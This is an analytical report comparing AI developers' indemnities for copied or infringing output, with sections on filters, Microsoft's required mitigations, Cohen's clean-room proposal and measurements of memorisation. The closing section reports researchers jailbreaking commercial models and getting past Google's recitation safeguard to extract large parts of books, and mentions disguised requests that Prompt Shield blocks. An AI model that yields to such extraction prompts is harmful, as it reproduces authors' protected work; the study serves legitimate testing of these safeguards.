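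OpenAI's contract is harsher than Anthropic's on defamation. The customer must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to "Customer Content", which includes both the prompt and the output. If the businesswoman sued OpenAI over a false sentence from its model, OpenAI would have a clearer right than Anthropic would to make the publisher pay.

OpenAI also promises not to materially reduce the output indemnity without the customer's written agreement. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. For a publisher whose books stay in print for decades, OpenAI's commitment could matter more than a slightly shorter list of exclusions.

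A July 2026 copy of Google Cloud's terms includes separate indemnities for output and for training data. Google warns that its generative services may produce "inaccurate or offensive" output and offers no indemnity for that. The table compares some limits on the three companies' output indemnities.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer edits the output | Excludes the part of a claim that arises from the edit | Excludes the claim | Covers only unmodified output |
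| The customer ignores or disables filters or citations | No specific carve-out | Excludes the claim | Excludes the claim |
| The customer keeps using the output after a rights holder complains | No specific carve-out | No specific carve-out | Excludes the claim |
| The claim is about a trademark used in trade | Excludes the claim | Excludes the claim | Excludes the claim |

How the contracts treat edited output could matter most in practice. Suppose the publisher cuts two adjectives from a generated page and is sued over a copied paragraph it left untouched. Under Anthropic's wording, the claim arises from the paragraph, so the publisher should still be covered. Read literally, OpenAI's and Google's terms would remove the cover, even though the edit did not cause the claim. An arbitrator or court might well reject that reading, because few professionals publish a draft unedited. But the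 publisher would have to win that argument before it could rely on the indemnity.

OpenAI's exclusion for combinations raises a similar problem. Businesses buy API access mainly to build the output into their own products. If every such product counted as a combination, the indemnity would cover very little of what API customers do, which presumably isn't what OpenAI intended.

The trademark carve-out excludes one of the most obvious examples of infringing output. If a model generates a logo that resembles a registered one and the customer trades under it, none of the three developers has to pay. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the customer can search the trademark register before it uses the logo. Unlike the developer, the customer also knows what each company sells and where, which partly determines whether two logos conflict. George Priest's theory, which assigns a loss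 to whoever can avoid it more cheaply, would predict this carve-out.

Most of the other carve-outs also concern things the customer controls, such as its data, its edits and whether it uses the filters. None of them refers to a failure rate, and none offers better terms to customers who choose a model that copies less. The conditions therefore don't indicate whether the developers offer indemnities because they measured a low rate of copying.

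The list of covered products that Google Cloud (2026) published on 22 April, and has since replaced, names whole families of models: Gemini and the older PaLM for text, Codey for code, Imagen for images and Veo for video. The indemnity applies to any "generally available" version. A new Gemini model therefore gains cover when Google moves it from preview to general release, with no separate condition about how often it copies. Google may test each model privately before then, but a customer could not tell from the list whether it had.

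### Free use, other companies' models and open models

Google's output indemnity applies only to services that the customer pays for. Its training-data indemnity applies whether or not the customer pays, and covers claims over the training of any Google model used in a generally available generative AI service, except open models. On this wording, a business using such a service for free would be covered if a newspaper brought a claim over Google's training, but not if the claim was that the model had reproduced one of the newspaper's articles.

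That difference fits the explanation that developers cover what they would have to defend anyway. Google would want to fight a claim about training whoever the defendant was, because the claim concerns Google's own conduct. A claim about a particular output depends much more on what the customer asked for and did with the result.

Google Cloud offers more than 200 models, many of them from other companies. It disclaims all liability for models supplied under separate terms, and its indemnities do not cover them. Customers who use Claude there, for instance, have to rely on Anthropic's indemnity. Google could measure how often these models copy their training data, since it runs many of them on its own machines. But it did not choose that data and would be a less obvious target for a lawsuit over it. Google might therefore be refusing to cover these models because it knows too little about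 them, lacks control over them, or is less likely to be sued.

Google's indemnity covers only Google models that it has not released under an open licence. It therefore leaves out Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, even when the customer runs Gemma on Google's cloud. Neither a lack of knowledge nor a lack of control explains this exclusion very well, because Google trained Gemma, knows what data it used, can test the model as thoroughly as Gemini, and can filter its output when hosting it. The reason may be commercial, since customers can get Gemma without paying Google for the model, or Google may not want to argue about which copy of a downloadable model produced a disputed passage.

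Other open-weight developers offer no indemnity in their licences either. Meta supplies its Llama 4 model and the model's output "as is", and requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that disclaims all warranties and liability. Someone who downloads a model can remove its filters and retrain it without the developer knowing. If the developer offered an indemnity, it would have to pay for claims over a model it can no longer monitor, usually without receiving anything in return.

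Businesses that buy AI through another company's software may also lack cover. Anthropic's indemnity covers its customer and the customer's staff, and OpenAI's covers its customer, but neither extends to the people who buy that customer's product. The software seller could indemnify them itself, but IPsoft, which sells business software with AI features, excludes infringement by output from its indemnity and disclaims the output's accuracy.

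Such refusals seem to be common. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, and Stanford's CodeX centre reported in March 2025 that 33% of AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, while 88% capped their own liability. The largest developers' customers are therefore unusually well protected. If the underlying models copied so rarely that the promise cost almost nothing, more of the companies reselling those models would probably make it too. Those that don't may lack the evidence to judge the risk, or the money to survive a large claim.

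### The same model without the promise

As they did in 2023, developers treat companies and individuals differently even when both use the same model. This difference helps test whether a low rate of copying explains the indemnities.

Anthropic applies its consumer terms to people who use its programming tool, Claude Code, through the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms to those who use it through the API or a Team or Enterprise plan. If a freelance programmer on a Max plan and an employee on a Team plan typed the same request and received the same copied function, Anthropic would defend only the employee's company.

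Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include no indemnity for the user and disclaim any warranty of accuracy or non-infringement. They cap Anthropic's total liability at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. If the freelancer paid $100 a month, Anthropic would owe at most $600 towards a $4 million judgment, and only if the freelancer could establish that Anthropic was liable at all. The terms also require the user to indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from the user's access to the service.

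Other consumer services have similar terms. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, the French service Le Chat and the hosted version of DeepSeek from the viewpoint of a consumer in the European Union. They collected 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025. For each service, two people separately answered 59 questions about the terms, on matters such as quality, liability and applicable law. Their answers differed 86 times across the six services, and they settled each difference with a colleague experienced in legal terms.

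None of the six companies gave any assurance of accuracy or accepted liability for output. All made users responsible for output, whether or not they paid. The number of disagreements suggests that even careful readers find these documents hard to follow, but the disclaimers of accuracy are among the plainest passages.

Pandit and colleagues conclude that either the services cannot achieve good enough quality or the companies are using disclaimers to avoid duties under EU consumer law. A company might also have a fairly accurate model but not want to insure every use that millions of strangers make of it. The six models surely differ in how often they are wrong, yet all six companies refuse to promise accuracy, so a consumer can't use the refusals to find the most reliable one. Pandit and colleagues also mention earlier research that found AI companies increasingly basing their terms on one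 another's, which would also make the disclaimers similar.

They argue that several of the terms may be unfair under EU law, in which case a court could disregard them. Consumers might then have some protection that the companies never meant to offer. Their study does not settle what a consumer could recover in court.

The business indemnities already exclude customers who knew or should have known that the output would infringe. Anthropic could offer individuals the same promise with the same exclusion. Individuals may make riskier requests than businesses do, such as for a story or picture of a famous character, but the exclusion would leave those who do to pay for any infringement claims themselves.

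A rights holder can try to sue Anthropic over a passage that Claude produced for a consumer just as it can over one produced for a company, so the developer's existing liability doesn't explain the difference in coverage either. Control over safeguards also fails to explain it. Consumers use the model through the developer's own website or app and, as Pandit and colleagues point out, cannot alter its filters. The developer has at least as much control there as over an API customer's product, so if control decided who received an indemnity, consumers would have a better claim to one than many businesses.

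Cost is a more serious objection. If a defence cost $1 million (an invented figure), one hopeless lawsuit would use up a year's fees from 833 subscribers paying $100 a month, but from only three or four customers paying $300,000 a year. But rights holders have less reason to sue individuals, who seldom publish much or have much money, so the expected cost of covering consumers might be quite low. The developers have not published figures that would settle this.

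Buyer demand was the simplest explanation of the difference in 2023, and it still fits best. An individual who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere, but Pandit and colleagues' results suggest that this wouldn't help. OpenAI draws a similar line among its business customers. Its output indemnity for ChatGPT names Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare but not ChatGPT Business, another version for organisations. Business customers are probably mostly smaller, which would also make them less able to insist on an indemnity.

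Demand is therefore the best of the four explanations for who receives cover, but it explains less well what the cover includes. Control over the cause of the loss fits most of the carve-outs, and liability that the developer faces anyway fits the wide promise on training data. A low failure rate may still have been necessary, since Anthropic and OpenAI would have been rash to offer uncapped indemnities if they expected copying and lawsuits to be frequent. But it cannot have been sufficient, because the freelancer with the Max plan has no indemnity.

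### New features without cover

None of the three developers indemnifies customers for products it has not fully released. OpenAI excludes services that it labels alpha, beta, preview or early access. Google Cloud excludes pre-release products and limits its liability for them to $25,000 or the contract's usual limit, whichever is lower. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* exclude beta services. An earlier version, *Service Specific Terms* (2025), limited Anthropic's liability for them to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever was lower, so the publisher paying $300,000 a year could have recovered at most $1,000 for a loss caused by a beta feature.

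Google's exclusion applies to all unfinished cloud products, including those unrelated to AI, so these exclusions may not show that developers cover only what they have measured. Software companies have good reasons not to guarantee a product they are still changing, whatever they know about its failures.

OpenAI's exclusion of one new feature, Prompt-to-Voice, seems less routine. The feature creates a synthetic voice from a written description, such as "an elderly sailor with a slight cough". ConductAtlas' *API Indemnity Exclusion Trademark Claims*, part of a service that tracks changes to online terms, dates the feature's appearance in OpenAI's terms to 17 October 2026. By 13 November OpenAI was excluding the feature and all its output from all its indemnities. The exclusion is in a separate clause that does not call the feature a beta, and that clause would have been unnecessary if the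 general beta exclusion applied.

OpenAI may already know that Prompt-to-Voice often produces voices resembling those of real people, but it seems at least as likely that OpenAI doesn't know how often this happens. A developer can compare generated text with a large collection of existing text, but nobody can compare a synthetic voice with the voice of everyone alive. People also disagree about how similar two voices must be for one to be an imitation, so it is unclear what counts as a failure.

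A developer can test a feature before release to estimate how often it produces a bad result, but it needs customers to use the feature to learn what they will ask for, who will complain and how many complaints will turn into claims. A few months of use could give OpenAI some of that information, but until then it would struggle to price an uncapped indemnity.

A person whose voice has been imitated might base a claim on rights in their identity rather than on copyright, and the law on those rights varies from place to place. OpenAI forbids customers to reproduce anyone's voice without consent, which makes the person who writes the description partly responsible.

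OpenAI's later terms could help show which explanation is more likely. If OpenAI begins to cover Prompt-to-Voice after a year or two of use, and the law on voices has not changed, inexperience was probably an important reason for the exclusion. If it extends cover to other new features but still excludes Prompt-to-Voice, the reason is more likely to be the particular risks of imitating a voice.

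## Safeguards tied to the copyright promise: Microsoft and Adobe

A developer that has promised to pay for copied output can lower its expected costs by making copying rarer. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub compare their models' output with known works, and they require many customers to keep that comparison switched on as a condition of the indemnity. This leaves much of the work to the customer. Adobe instead chooses the pictures used to train its image generator, Firefly, so its customers have nothing to configure.

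### GitHub Copilot and its filter

GitHub added Copilot's filter for public code in June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), it let programmers block suggestions of 150 characters or more that matched public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks.

The filter was originally one of several conditions for cover. Under early terms for Copilot's business plan, GitHub would defend a customer up to $500,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever was greater. The customer had to turn on every filter, follow "reasonable" practices for reviewing code, and use Copilot's suggestion unaltered, so renaming one variable could have lost them the defence. GitHub then dropped most of these conditions, and its *Updates to Customer Terms* lists the changes.

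| Date | Change to the Copilot terms |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Removed the dollar limit and the condition about code review, including for existing business customers |
| June 2023 | Required one filter, Duplicate Detection, set to "Block", instead of all filters |
| September 2023 | Removed the condition that the code be identical to Copilot's suggestion |
| September 2024 | Moved the filter rule to a list of required mitigations that Microsoft maintains |
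| March 2026 | Replaced the Copilot terms, for new subscriptions and renewals, with terms for all of GitHub's generative AI products |

GitHub dropped its cap on payouts and its conditions on how customers reviewed and edited code, but it kept the filter requirement. This fits the explanation that developers cover what they can control. GitHub can check a setting in its own product, but it would have had to argue in every case about whether the customer's engineers had been careful enough.

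Microsoft has since relaxed the rule. Its *GitHub Offerings*, a superseded part of its contract, excluded any customer that had not chosen "Block" from its promise of a defence. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* now also allows a setting that displays the match with its source and licence, provided the customer complies with that licence. Complying with the MIT licence is easy, since it requires little more than keeping a copyright notice, but the GPL can require a company that distributes its program to release the source code, which could be very expensive. GitHub's sample logs include matches under both licences, and others for which it found no licence. A customer can't comply with a licence it can't identify, so deleting that code would be safest.

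Customers could easily miss this alternative. Microsoft's training course *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code* teaches that they must block matching code for GitHub to take responsibility.

The filter takes a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, and searches for matches in an index of every public repository on GitHub.com. The index covers billions of files, but GitHub limits each search to 10 to 20 milliseconds so that programmers don't have to wait. If the filter finds a match and the customer has chosen to block matches, GitHub shortens or discards the suggestion. The index leaves out private repositories and code published elsewhere, and GitHub updates it only every few months.

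Comparing characters is a narrow test of copying. Suppose Copilot reproduces a sorting routine but writes "total" wherever the original had "sum". If the word occurs in every other line, the copy may have no stretch of 150 characters identical to the original, and a filter that ignores only differences in spacing could miss it. A translation into another programming language would probably pass too. Either could still infringe, because the legal test is whether two works are substantially similar, not identical.

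But the filter catches the copies that a rights holder could find with an ordinary text search. In the cost formula, it probably lowers *h*, the chance that a copy leads to a claim, as well as *f*, the rate of copying. So it could save GitHub more in legal costs than its effect on copying alone would suggest.

The filter also doesn't work with every product. *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, a Microsoft blog post from November (jorgebalderas, 2025), noted that it did not apply to Copilot's coding agent, which carries out programming tasks largely by itself. GitHub lists the agent's matches in a log instead. A customer that wants to follow the licences has to read that log, even though the agent is meant to save people from supervising every line.

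GitHub even covers pre-release software, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exclude. Since 9 July 2025, its indemnity for large customers has included this software and its output, without the usual liability cap. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) says the company wanted to make it easier for enterprises to try new features. Individual users did not get this protection. GitHub can hardly have known how often unreleased features would copy code, so the change looks like a response to demand. It also suggests that the other developers could cover their beta products if they had enough reason to.

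### Microsoft's conditions for Azure OpenAI

Microsoft's wider promise, now called the Customer Copyright Commitment, covers more than copyright. At launch, it also covered claims over patents, trade secrets and the right of publicity (a person's control over commercial use of their identity), but it expressly excluded defamation (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft had therefore considered covering false statements about people and decided against it, though it gave no reason.

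A June 2026 copy of the contract sets five conditions. The customer must not have disabled or evaded the safety systems, must have the right to use its input, and must not use or modify the output in a way that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe. The claim must not concern a trademark used in trade. Customers that can configure the safety systems themselves must also have carried out every measure on Microsoft's separate list.

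On this wording, Microsoft would still defend a publisher that had innocently cut two adjectives from a copied page. This protection is clearer than what OpenAI or Google offers. Microsoft seems to have become more generous, since its launch announcement excluded modifications of the output.

The phrase "should know" could still cause trouble. Cherry, an analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023), pointed out that people often don't realise they have no right to use something, because exceptions such as fair use are hard to interpret. Cherry also thought customers might assume they were indemnified and use Copilot as much as they liked, a moral hazard that Microsoft's conditions have to limit.

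The separate list applies to Azure OpenAI, which businesses use to build their own applications on OpenAI's models, and to other configurable services. It does not apply to ready-made Copilots whose safety systems Microsoft has already set. A newspaper group that uses Azure OpenAI to build a tool for drafting local news, for example, would have to do the following to be covered.

**System instructions.** The group must include a metaprompt, an instruction sent with every request that tells the model not to infringe copyright. Microsoft supplies a sample, so this takes almost no work. The instruction may not prevent much infringement, because a model can reproduce a passage without detecting that it is copyrighted.

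For open-ended writing, the group must set Microsoft's protected-text filter to block matches rather than display them with a citation.

**Detection of protected code.** If the tool also wrote software, the group could choose whether to block or display output that matches public code, as with GitHub Copilot. Treating code differently from newspaper articles is reasonable, since public code often has a licence that permits reuse and articles seldom do.

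**Protection against jailbreaks.** Applications that generate text or code must also use Prompt Shield, which blocks attempts to bypass the model's restrictions. Without it, a user could try to get the lyrics of a copyrighted song by disguising the request as a translation exercise.

**Testing and record keeping.** The group must test its tool for copied material, for instance by having staff try to make it copy, and must deal with any "significant ongoing reproduction" it finds. It must keep a report of the results and remedies, and give this to Microsoft if the group makes a claim.

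All these requirements took effect on 1 December 2023. Microsoft has since added a rule for customers that use the filter asynchronously, where the user sees the text while the filter is still checking it. Since 21 May 2024, the commitment has not covered text that the filter flags afterwards, but it still covers code flagged this way if the customer complies with the licence.

With its testing requirement, Microsoft comes closer to asking customers for a failure rate than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google do in their contracts. But Microsoft doesn't say how much copying is acceptable, and customers have to hand over their test reports only if there is a claim, so Microsoft might never see the results from customers who aren't sued.

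A customer that skips a measure risks losing the whole defence. Microsoft requires the customer to prove that it complied with every relevant condition, even if the missing measure would have made no difference. The newspaper group could run an excellent filter for three years and still lose its cover because it couldn't find its test report. Anthropic's exclusions, by contrast, remove cover only for the part of a claim they describe.

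These conditions are an alternative to partial cover, the usual compromise in Wehrt's model of moral hazard. Microsoft covers the full loss but requires precautions that leave evidence, such as a setting or a written report. It cannot similarly check whether an editor noticed that a paragraph sounded familiar.

The list has changed little since 2023, although Microsoft can extend it. Existing customers get six months to adopt a new measure, while conditions on new products can apply from launch. Microsoft has also applied the list to more products. Copilot Studio, a tool for building chatbots and agents, joined the commitment on 1 June 2025, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Copilot Studio copyright protection with conditions*.

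### What the text filter misses

Microsoft's text filter looks for four kinds of material. The table gives the main thresholds that Microsoft has published.

| Material | What the filter should flag |
|---|---|
| Song lyrics | More than 11 words |
| News | More than 200 characters, copied or substantially similar |
| Selected web content | More than 200 characters from the health website WebMD |
| Recipes | Stories, names or creative descriptions of 40 characters or more |

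The filter can therefore catch some close paraphrases as well as exact copies. It will probably let through a short factual summary of a news story or a new song in the style of ABBA. That is mostly the right result, because copyright protects how a work expresses its ideas, not the ideas themselves or the general style. A loose paraphrase that keeps a story's characters and plot may infringe, but it is harder to catch because it may share few phrases with the original.

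Microsoft suggests using the filter to screen for excerpts from books, but none of the filter's four categories covers fiction. If the newspaper group's tool inserted a page from a thriller, the filter might miss it. The group would still be covered if it had met the other conditions, because the contract requires it to run the filter, regardless of what the filter catches.

Images are a clearer case because Microsoft's list has no additional requirement for image models, so a customer can be covered without any filter that compares pictures with known works. Control over a safeguard explains why Microsoft imposes conditions on text and code, but not fully why the promise covers so much that the filters don't detect. Microsoft may expect claims to be rare, or may have built safeguards into the image models that customers don't need to configure.

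Microsoft warns that the index behind its code filter stops at 6 April 2023, so the filter can't detect code added to GitHub since then. This mattered little for models trained before that date, which could not have memorised later code, but it matters more with each new model. GitHub, by contrast, keeps refreshing the index it uses for Copilot.

### Adobe's training data

Adobe tries to prevent the problem earlier, when it chooses training data. It says it trained the first Firefly model on pictures from Adobe Stock, its marketplace for licensed images, and on openly licensed or out-of-copyright work. It advertises Firefly as safe for commercial use and offers business customers an indemnity for eligible output. An advertising agency that generates a picture with Firefly doesn't have to write a metaprompt or keep a test report.

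Licensed data gives Adobe a much better answer than its rivals have if a photographer claims that training was unlawful, because Adobe can point to the contract under which the photographer supplied the picture. The model should also be less likely to reproduce a famous film character if its training data contains few pictures of that character.

In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the images used to train Firefly were AI-generated, including some made with Midjourney, a rival generator. People had uploaded these images to Adobe Stock. Adobe replied that it moderates all submissions to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names.

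The report weakened the claim that Adobe knew where its training data came from. Contributors can license only the rights they have, so if Midjourney had produced a picture that closely resembled a protected illustration, the contributor who submitted it could not have given Adobe permission to use the illustrator's work. Adobe would have had to notice the resemblance itself, which is easy with a famous cartoon character but very hard with a little-known watercolour.

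The 5% share made Adobe's promise depend on the quality of its moderation as well as on its licences. This doesn't establish that Firefly copied anything, and moderation may have removed most of the risky pictures. The share is also small compared with that of unlicensed images in a training set gathered from across the web.

### Cohen's clean room

Even a fully licensed dataset would not rule out copying, because a licensed work can contain expression from another work. A model trained on a licensed parody of an album cover, for example, might reproduce parts of the original cover, whose owner never gave permission. Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, makes this point in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025, revised February 2026), which examines what a developer could guarantee to a user who does nothing to cause copying.

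An earlier definition, by Vyas, Kakade and Barak, required a model to behave much like one that never had access to the work in question. Cohen proves that a model can meet this definition and still reveal its training data. The definition limits what each answer can disclose but not what many answers can disclose together, so a user who asks enough questions could reconstruct the entire dataset.

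Cohen's alternative is borrowed from a software industry practice that lawyers call a clean room. A company that wants to make a compatible product can give its engineers a description of what a rival's program does without letting them see the code, so any similarity in the result must be a coincidence.

To apply the idea to a model, let *D* be its training data and *c* a copyrighted work. A second model is trained on *D* without anything that stems from *c*, including copies and adaptations. Let *τ* be the probability of an outcome when someone uses the real model, and *τ₋c* the probability of the same outcome when the same person uses the second model. The person may know *c* from elsewhere, as most people know some famous songs.

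A user is ***β*-blameless** if, for every work *c*,

*τ₋c*(the result resembles *c*, or a copyrighted work from which nothing in *D* stems) ≤ *β*

A training method is **(*κ*, *β*)-clean** if, for every *β*-blameless user,

*τ*(the result resembles any copyrighted work) ≤ *κ*

"Resembles" here means "is substantially similar to" in the legal sense. So under this definition, people who would almost never copy a work when using a model that wasn't trained on it will rarely copy it when using the real model.

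Cohen shows that developers could achieve this with two ingredients. One is differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any single item, usually by adding random noise. Adding or removing one item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e^ε*, plus a small allowance *δ*. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection.

The other ingredient is what Cohen calls a golden dataset, in which no more than one item stems from any copyrighted work. This is stricter than deleting duplicate files. The dataset could include either the *Abbey Road* album cover or a parody of it, but not both. If a song appeared 300 times, limiting the influence of each copy would do little to limit the influence of all 300. In a golden dataset, removing everything that stems from *c* means removing one item at most, so differential privacy gives

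*τ*(the result resembles *c*) ≤ *e^ε* · *β* + *δ*

If the data draws on *N* copyrighted works, adding up these limits, and allowing another *β* for works outside the data, gives the overall guarantee:

*κ* = (*e^ε* · *N* + 1) · *β* + *N* · *δ*

The user's *β* must be very small for the formula to give a meaningful limit. Suppose *ε* is 5, so *e^ε* is about 148, *N* is 20,000 and *δ* is negligible. If *β* is one in a billion, the chance of copying is at most about 0.3%. If *β* is one in a million, the limit is almost 3, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could reach one of those two values, but does not estimate *β*.

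In Cohen's example, there are 200,000 works and a person writing a wedding toast accepts a 10% risk. The paper puts the necessary *β* at about one in a million, but the formula requires about three in a billion. The example appears to have left out the factor *e^ε*. The theorem is unaffected, but the guarantee is harder to use at that scale than the example suggests.

Cohen derives a simple indemnity from this framework, in which the developer pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Suppose a card company generates a verse that matches a protected poem, and experts for each side search the training data. If they find the poem forty times, the developer pays, regardless of the card company's prompt or later edits. If they find it once, the developer doesn't pay, because differential privacy limited what the model could have learned from a single copy, and the card company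 probably caused the copying or was very unlucky.

This indemnity sets no conditions on the user's behaviour, but it doesn't cover every claim. Its advantage is that disputes would concern a fact the parties can check. Cohen considers OpenAI's present exclusions sensible but notes that applying them could require a complicated reconstruction of how someone made the work, including the prompts and other software they used. A developer could choose its level of risk by deciding how much to spend on cleaning its data, and could make its data suppliers responsible for duplicates they missed. The indemnity would thus directly reward developers for cleaning their data, while Microsoft's conditions on its customers don't directly reward any mitigation.

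Cohen calls it "hopeless" to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch. A dataset of tens of thousands of items might be feasible, though expensive, because specialists would have to judge whether any two items drew on the same protected work. That could be enough to fine-tune an existing model for a narrow task, but fine-tuning on clean data would not remove passages the original model had already memorised.

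Nobody, including the user, can verify that the user is blameless. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid the influence of works they know, except that they seem to do it every day. The proposal also concerns who should pay, not who is liable under existing law, so a court could still hold the card company liable to the poet even if the poem appeared in the data only once.

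### Whether the promises led to investment

The best evidence that a promise led to a new safeguard comes from Azure. Microsoft released a preview of its protected-material detection in November 2023, the same month it extended its indemnity to Azure OpenAI. From 1 December it required customers to use the detection. Microsoft did not make the detection generally available until September 2024, so for nine months the indemnity depended partly on a filter still in preview.

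The timing suggests that Microsoft planned the filter and the indemnity together. Sherry_Shao (2024), a Microsoft employee, wrote in *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety* that many customers were "apprehensive about the risk of IP infringement claims" and that the company had introduced the feature in response. But the same worry had prompted the indemnity, so Microsoft might have built the filter even without it.

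GitHub Copilot's filter seems to have come before the indemnity. GitHub introduced it in June 2022, about six months before launching the business plan whose terms made it a condition of cover. Individual subscribers can also use the filter but have no indemnity, so the indemnity can't be GitHub's only reason for maintaining it. When GitHub later added the option to see matches, it explained that some programmers wanted to learn from similar code or credit its author, which would be good reasons for the feature even without the risk of lawsuits.

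Lawsuits against developers are another reason for safeguards. Music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over song lyrics, and in an agreement that the court approved in January 2025, Anthropic agreed to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. Because it was sued directly, Anthropic would have had a reason to block lyrics even if it had never indemnified a customer. GitHub's motive is less clear. It announced its plans for showing matches on 1 November 2022, the same month the class action over Copilot began, and it may have been responding to critics as well as users.

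The promises probably did more to increase the use of existing safeguards than to produce new ones. Smith and Nowbar argued that requiring customers to use the filters would create incentives "for everyone to better respect copyright concerns". A business that would otherwise have switched off a filter because it interrupted legitimate work would now lose an uncapped legal defence by doing so. Microsoft hasn't reported how many Azure customers changed their settings for this reason, or how much less their applications copied afterwards. The code index stops in April 2023, which suggests that requiring customers to run a filter gives Microsoft only a limited incentive to keep improving it.

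## What is known about copied output, and who has paid for it

How much a filter saves a developer depends on how often its model would copy without one. In 2023 the developers called copying uncommon but gave no rate for their chat models. Researchers have since measured copying both when people make ordinary requests and when someone tries to make a model recite a book.

### Ordinary requests

In 2021 GitHub published a study suggesting that its coding model rarely copied in normal use. Aerni, Rando and colleagues wrote in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), published about a year after most of the indemnities, that nobody had done the same for chat models. They gave eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 harmless prompts for things like travel blogs, film reviews and tutorials. They then searched ten terabytes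 of web text for exact matches with the answers, excluding anything supplied by the prompt.

The main measure was the share of an answer's characters that were in a matching string of at least 50 characters, or about eight words. The average ranged from 7% for Google's Gemini models to 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations with older models.

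These percentages are weak evidence of infringement, because many of the matching strings were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which no author could reasonably sue over. Longer matches were much less common. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters, roughly a long paragraph.

At those rates, a company that generated a million texts would get 25,000 with a copied string of 100 characters but only 100 with one of 1,000. The failure rate for copying therefore varies 250-fold depending on how long a match must be to count. The lower rate happens to equal the 1 in 10,000 assumed for copied output in the invented cost example at the start.

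Even a long match may be harmless. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text with credit. Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server. Code appeared in six of the nine longest matches that Aerni and colleagues examined, although they had set no explicit programming tasks. But the web text they checked against stopped at March 2022 and left out private sources, so they probably missed some copying.

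Explanatory writing overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing did, and the overlap averaged more than 27% for encyclopedia entries. A publisher of reference books therefore runs a greater risk than a publisher of short stories, but a developer gives both the same indemnity.

Some of the overlap came from memorisation rather than coincidence. The models' news stories about real events overlapped almost twice as much for events from before their training ended as for later ones. People copied less, and the typical human text contained no match of 50 characters. Some film reviewers had plainly plagiarised, though. Of 135 human reviews that overlapped with the web by at least 80%, 122 were copies of earlier reviews.

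Aerni and colleagues also told the models not to reproduce existing text. This cut the average overlap of Meta's Llama 3.1 models from about 16% to about 6%, but models still occasionally produced copied strings of 600 to 700 characters. The instruction Microsoft requires its Azure customers to use may similarly remove many short matches that nobody would sue over, but fewer of the long ones.

OpenAI had described "regurgitation" as rare unless someone deliberately provoked it. Aerni and colleagues objected that it also happened with innocent prompts. They were clearly right about short strings, but 1 in 10,000 is rare by most standards. Only longer passages are likely to cost a developer much.

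### Extracting whole books

People who deliberately try to extract a book can get far more copied text. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a book's opening words, asked the model to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak.

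They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appear in the same order as in the book. The share recovered is *m / B*, where *m* is the number of words in those passages and *B* is the number of words in the book. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of asking the model to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
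| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank them. All four models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may copy more or less.

*Harry Potter* isn't typical, either. Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that another model had memorised heavily, according to an earlier study, and even so most of their attempts recovered 10% or less. The method failed on every model for one of the thirteen, the romance novel *The Duchess War*. It also failed for a novel from July 2025, which they had added as a check because it came out too late for any of the models to have trained on it. But a small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok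 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

By this measure, GPT-4.1 copied nothing from *A Game of Thrones*, but it did write scenes that used the novel's characters and events in different words. Copyright can protect characters and events too, so a count of matching words may miss some infringement.

The researchers told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of the 90 days. Google's safeguard against reciting copyrighted material had interrupted some early runs, but the researchers got around it. Such safeguards seem better at preventing accidental copying than at stopping a determined user.

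Fine-tuning may make it harder to tell accidental copying from intentional copying. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can make a model reproduce books from its earlier training data. The researchers fine-tuned three models on one author's work, then gave them plot summaries of passages from a different book. They reported that the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books.

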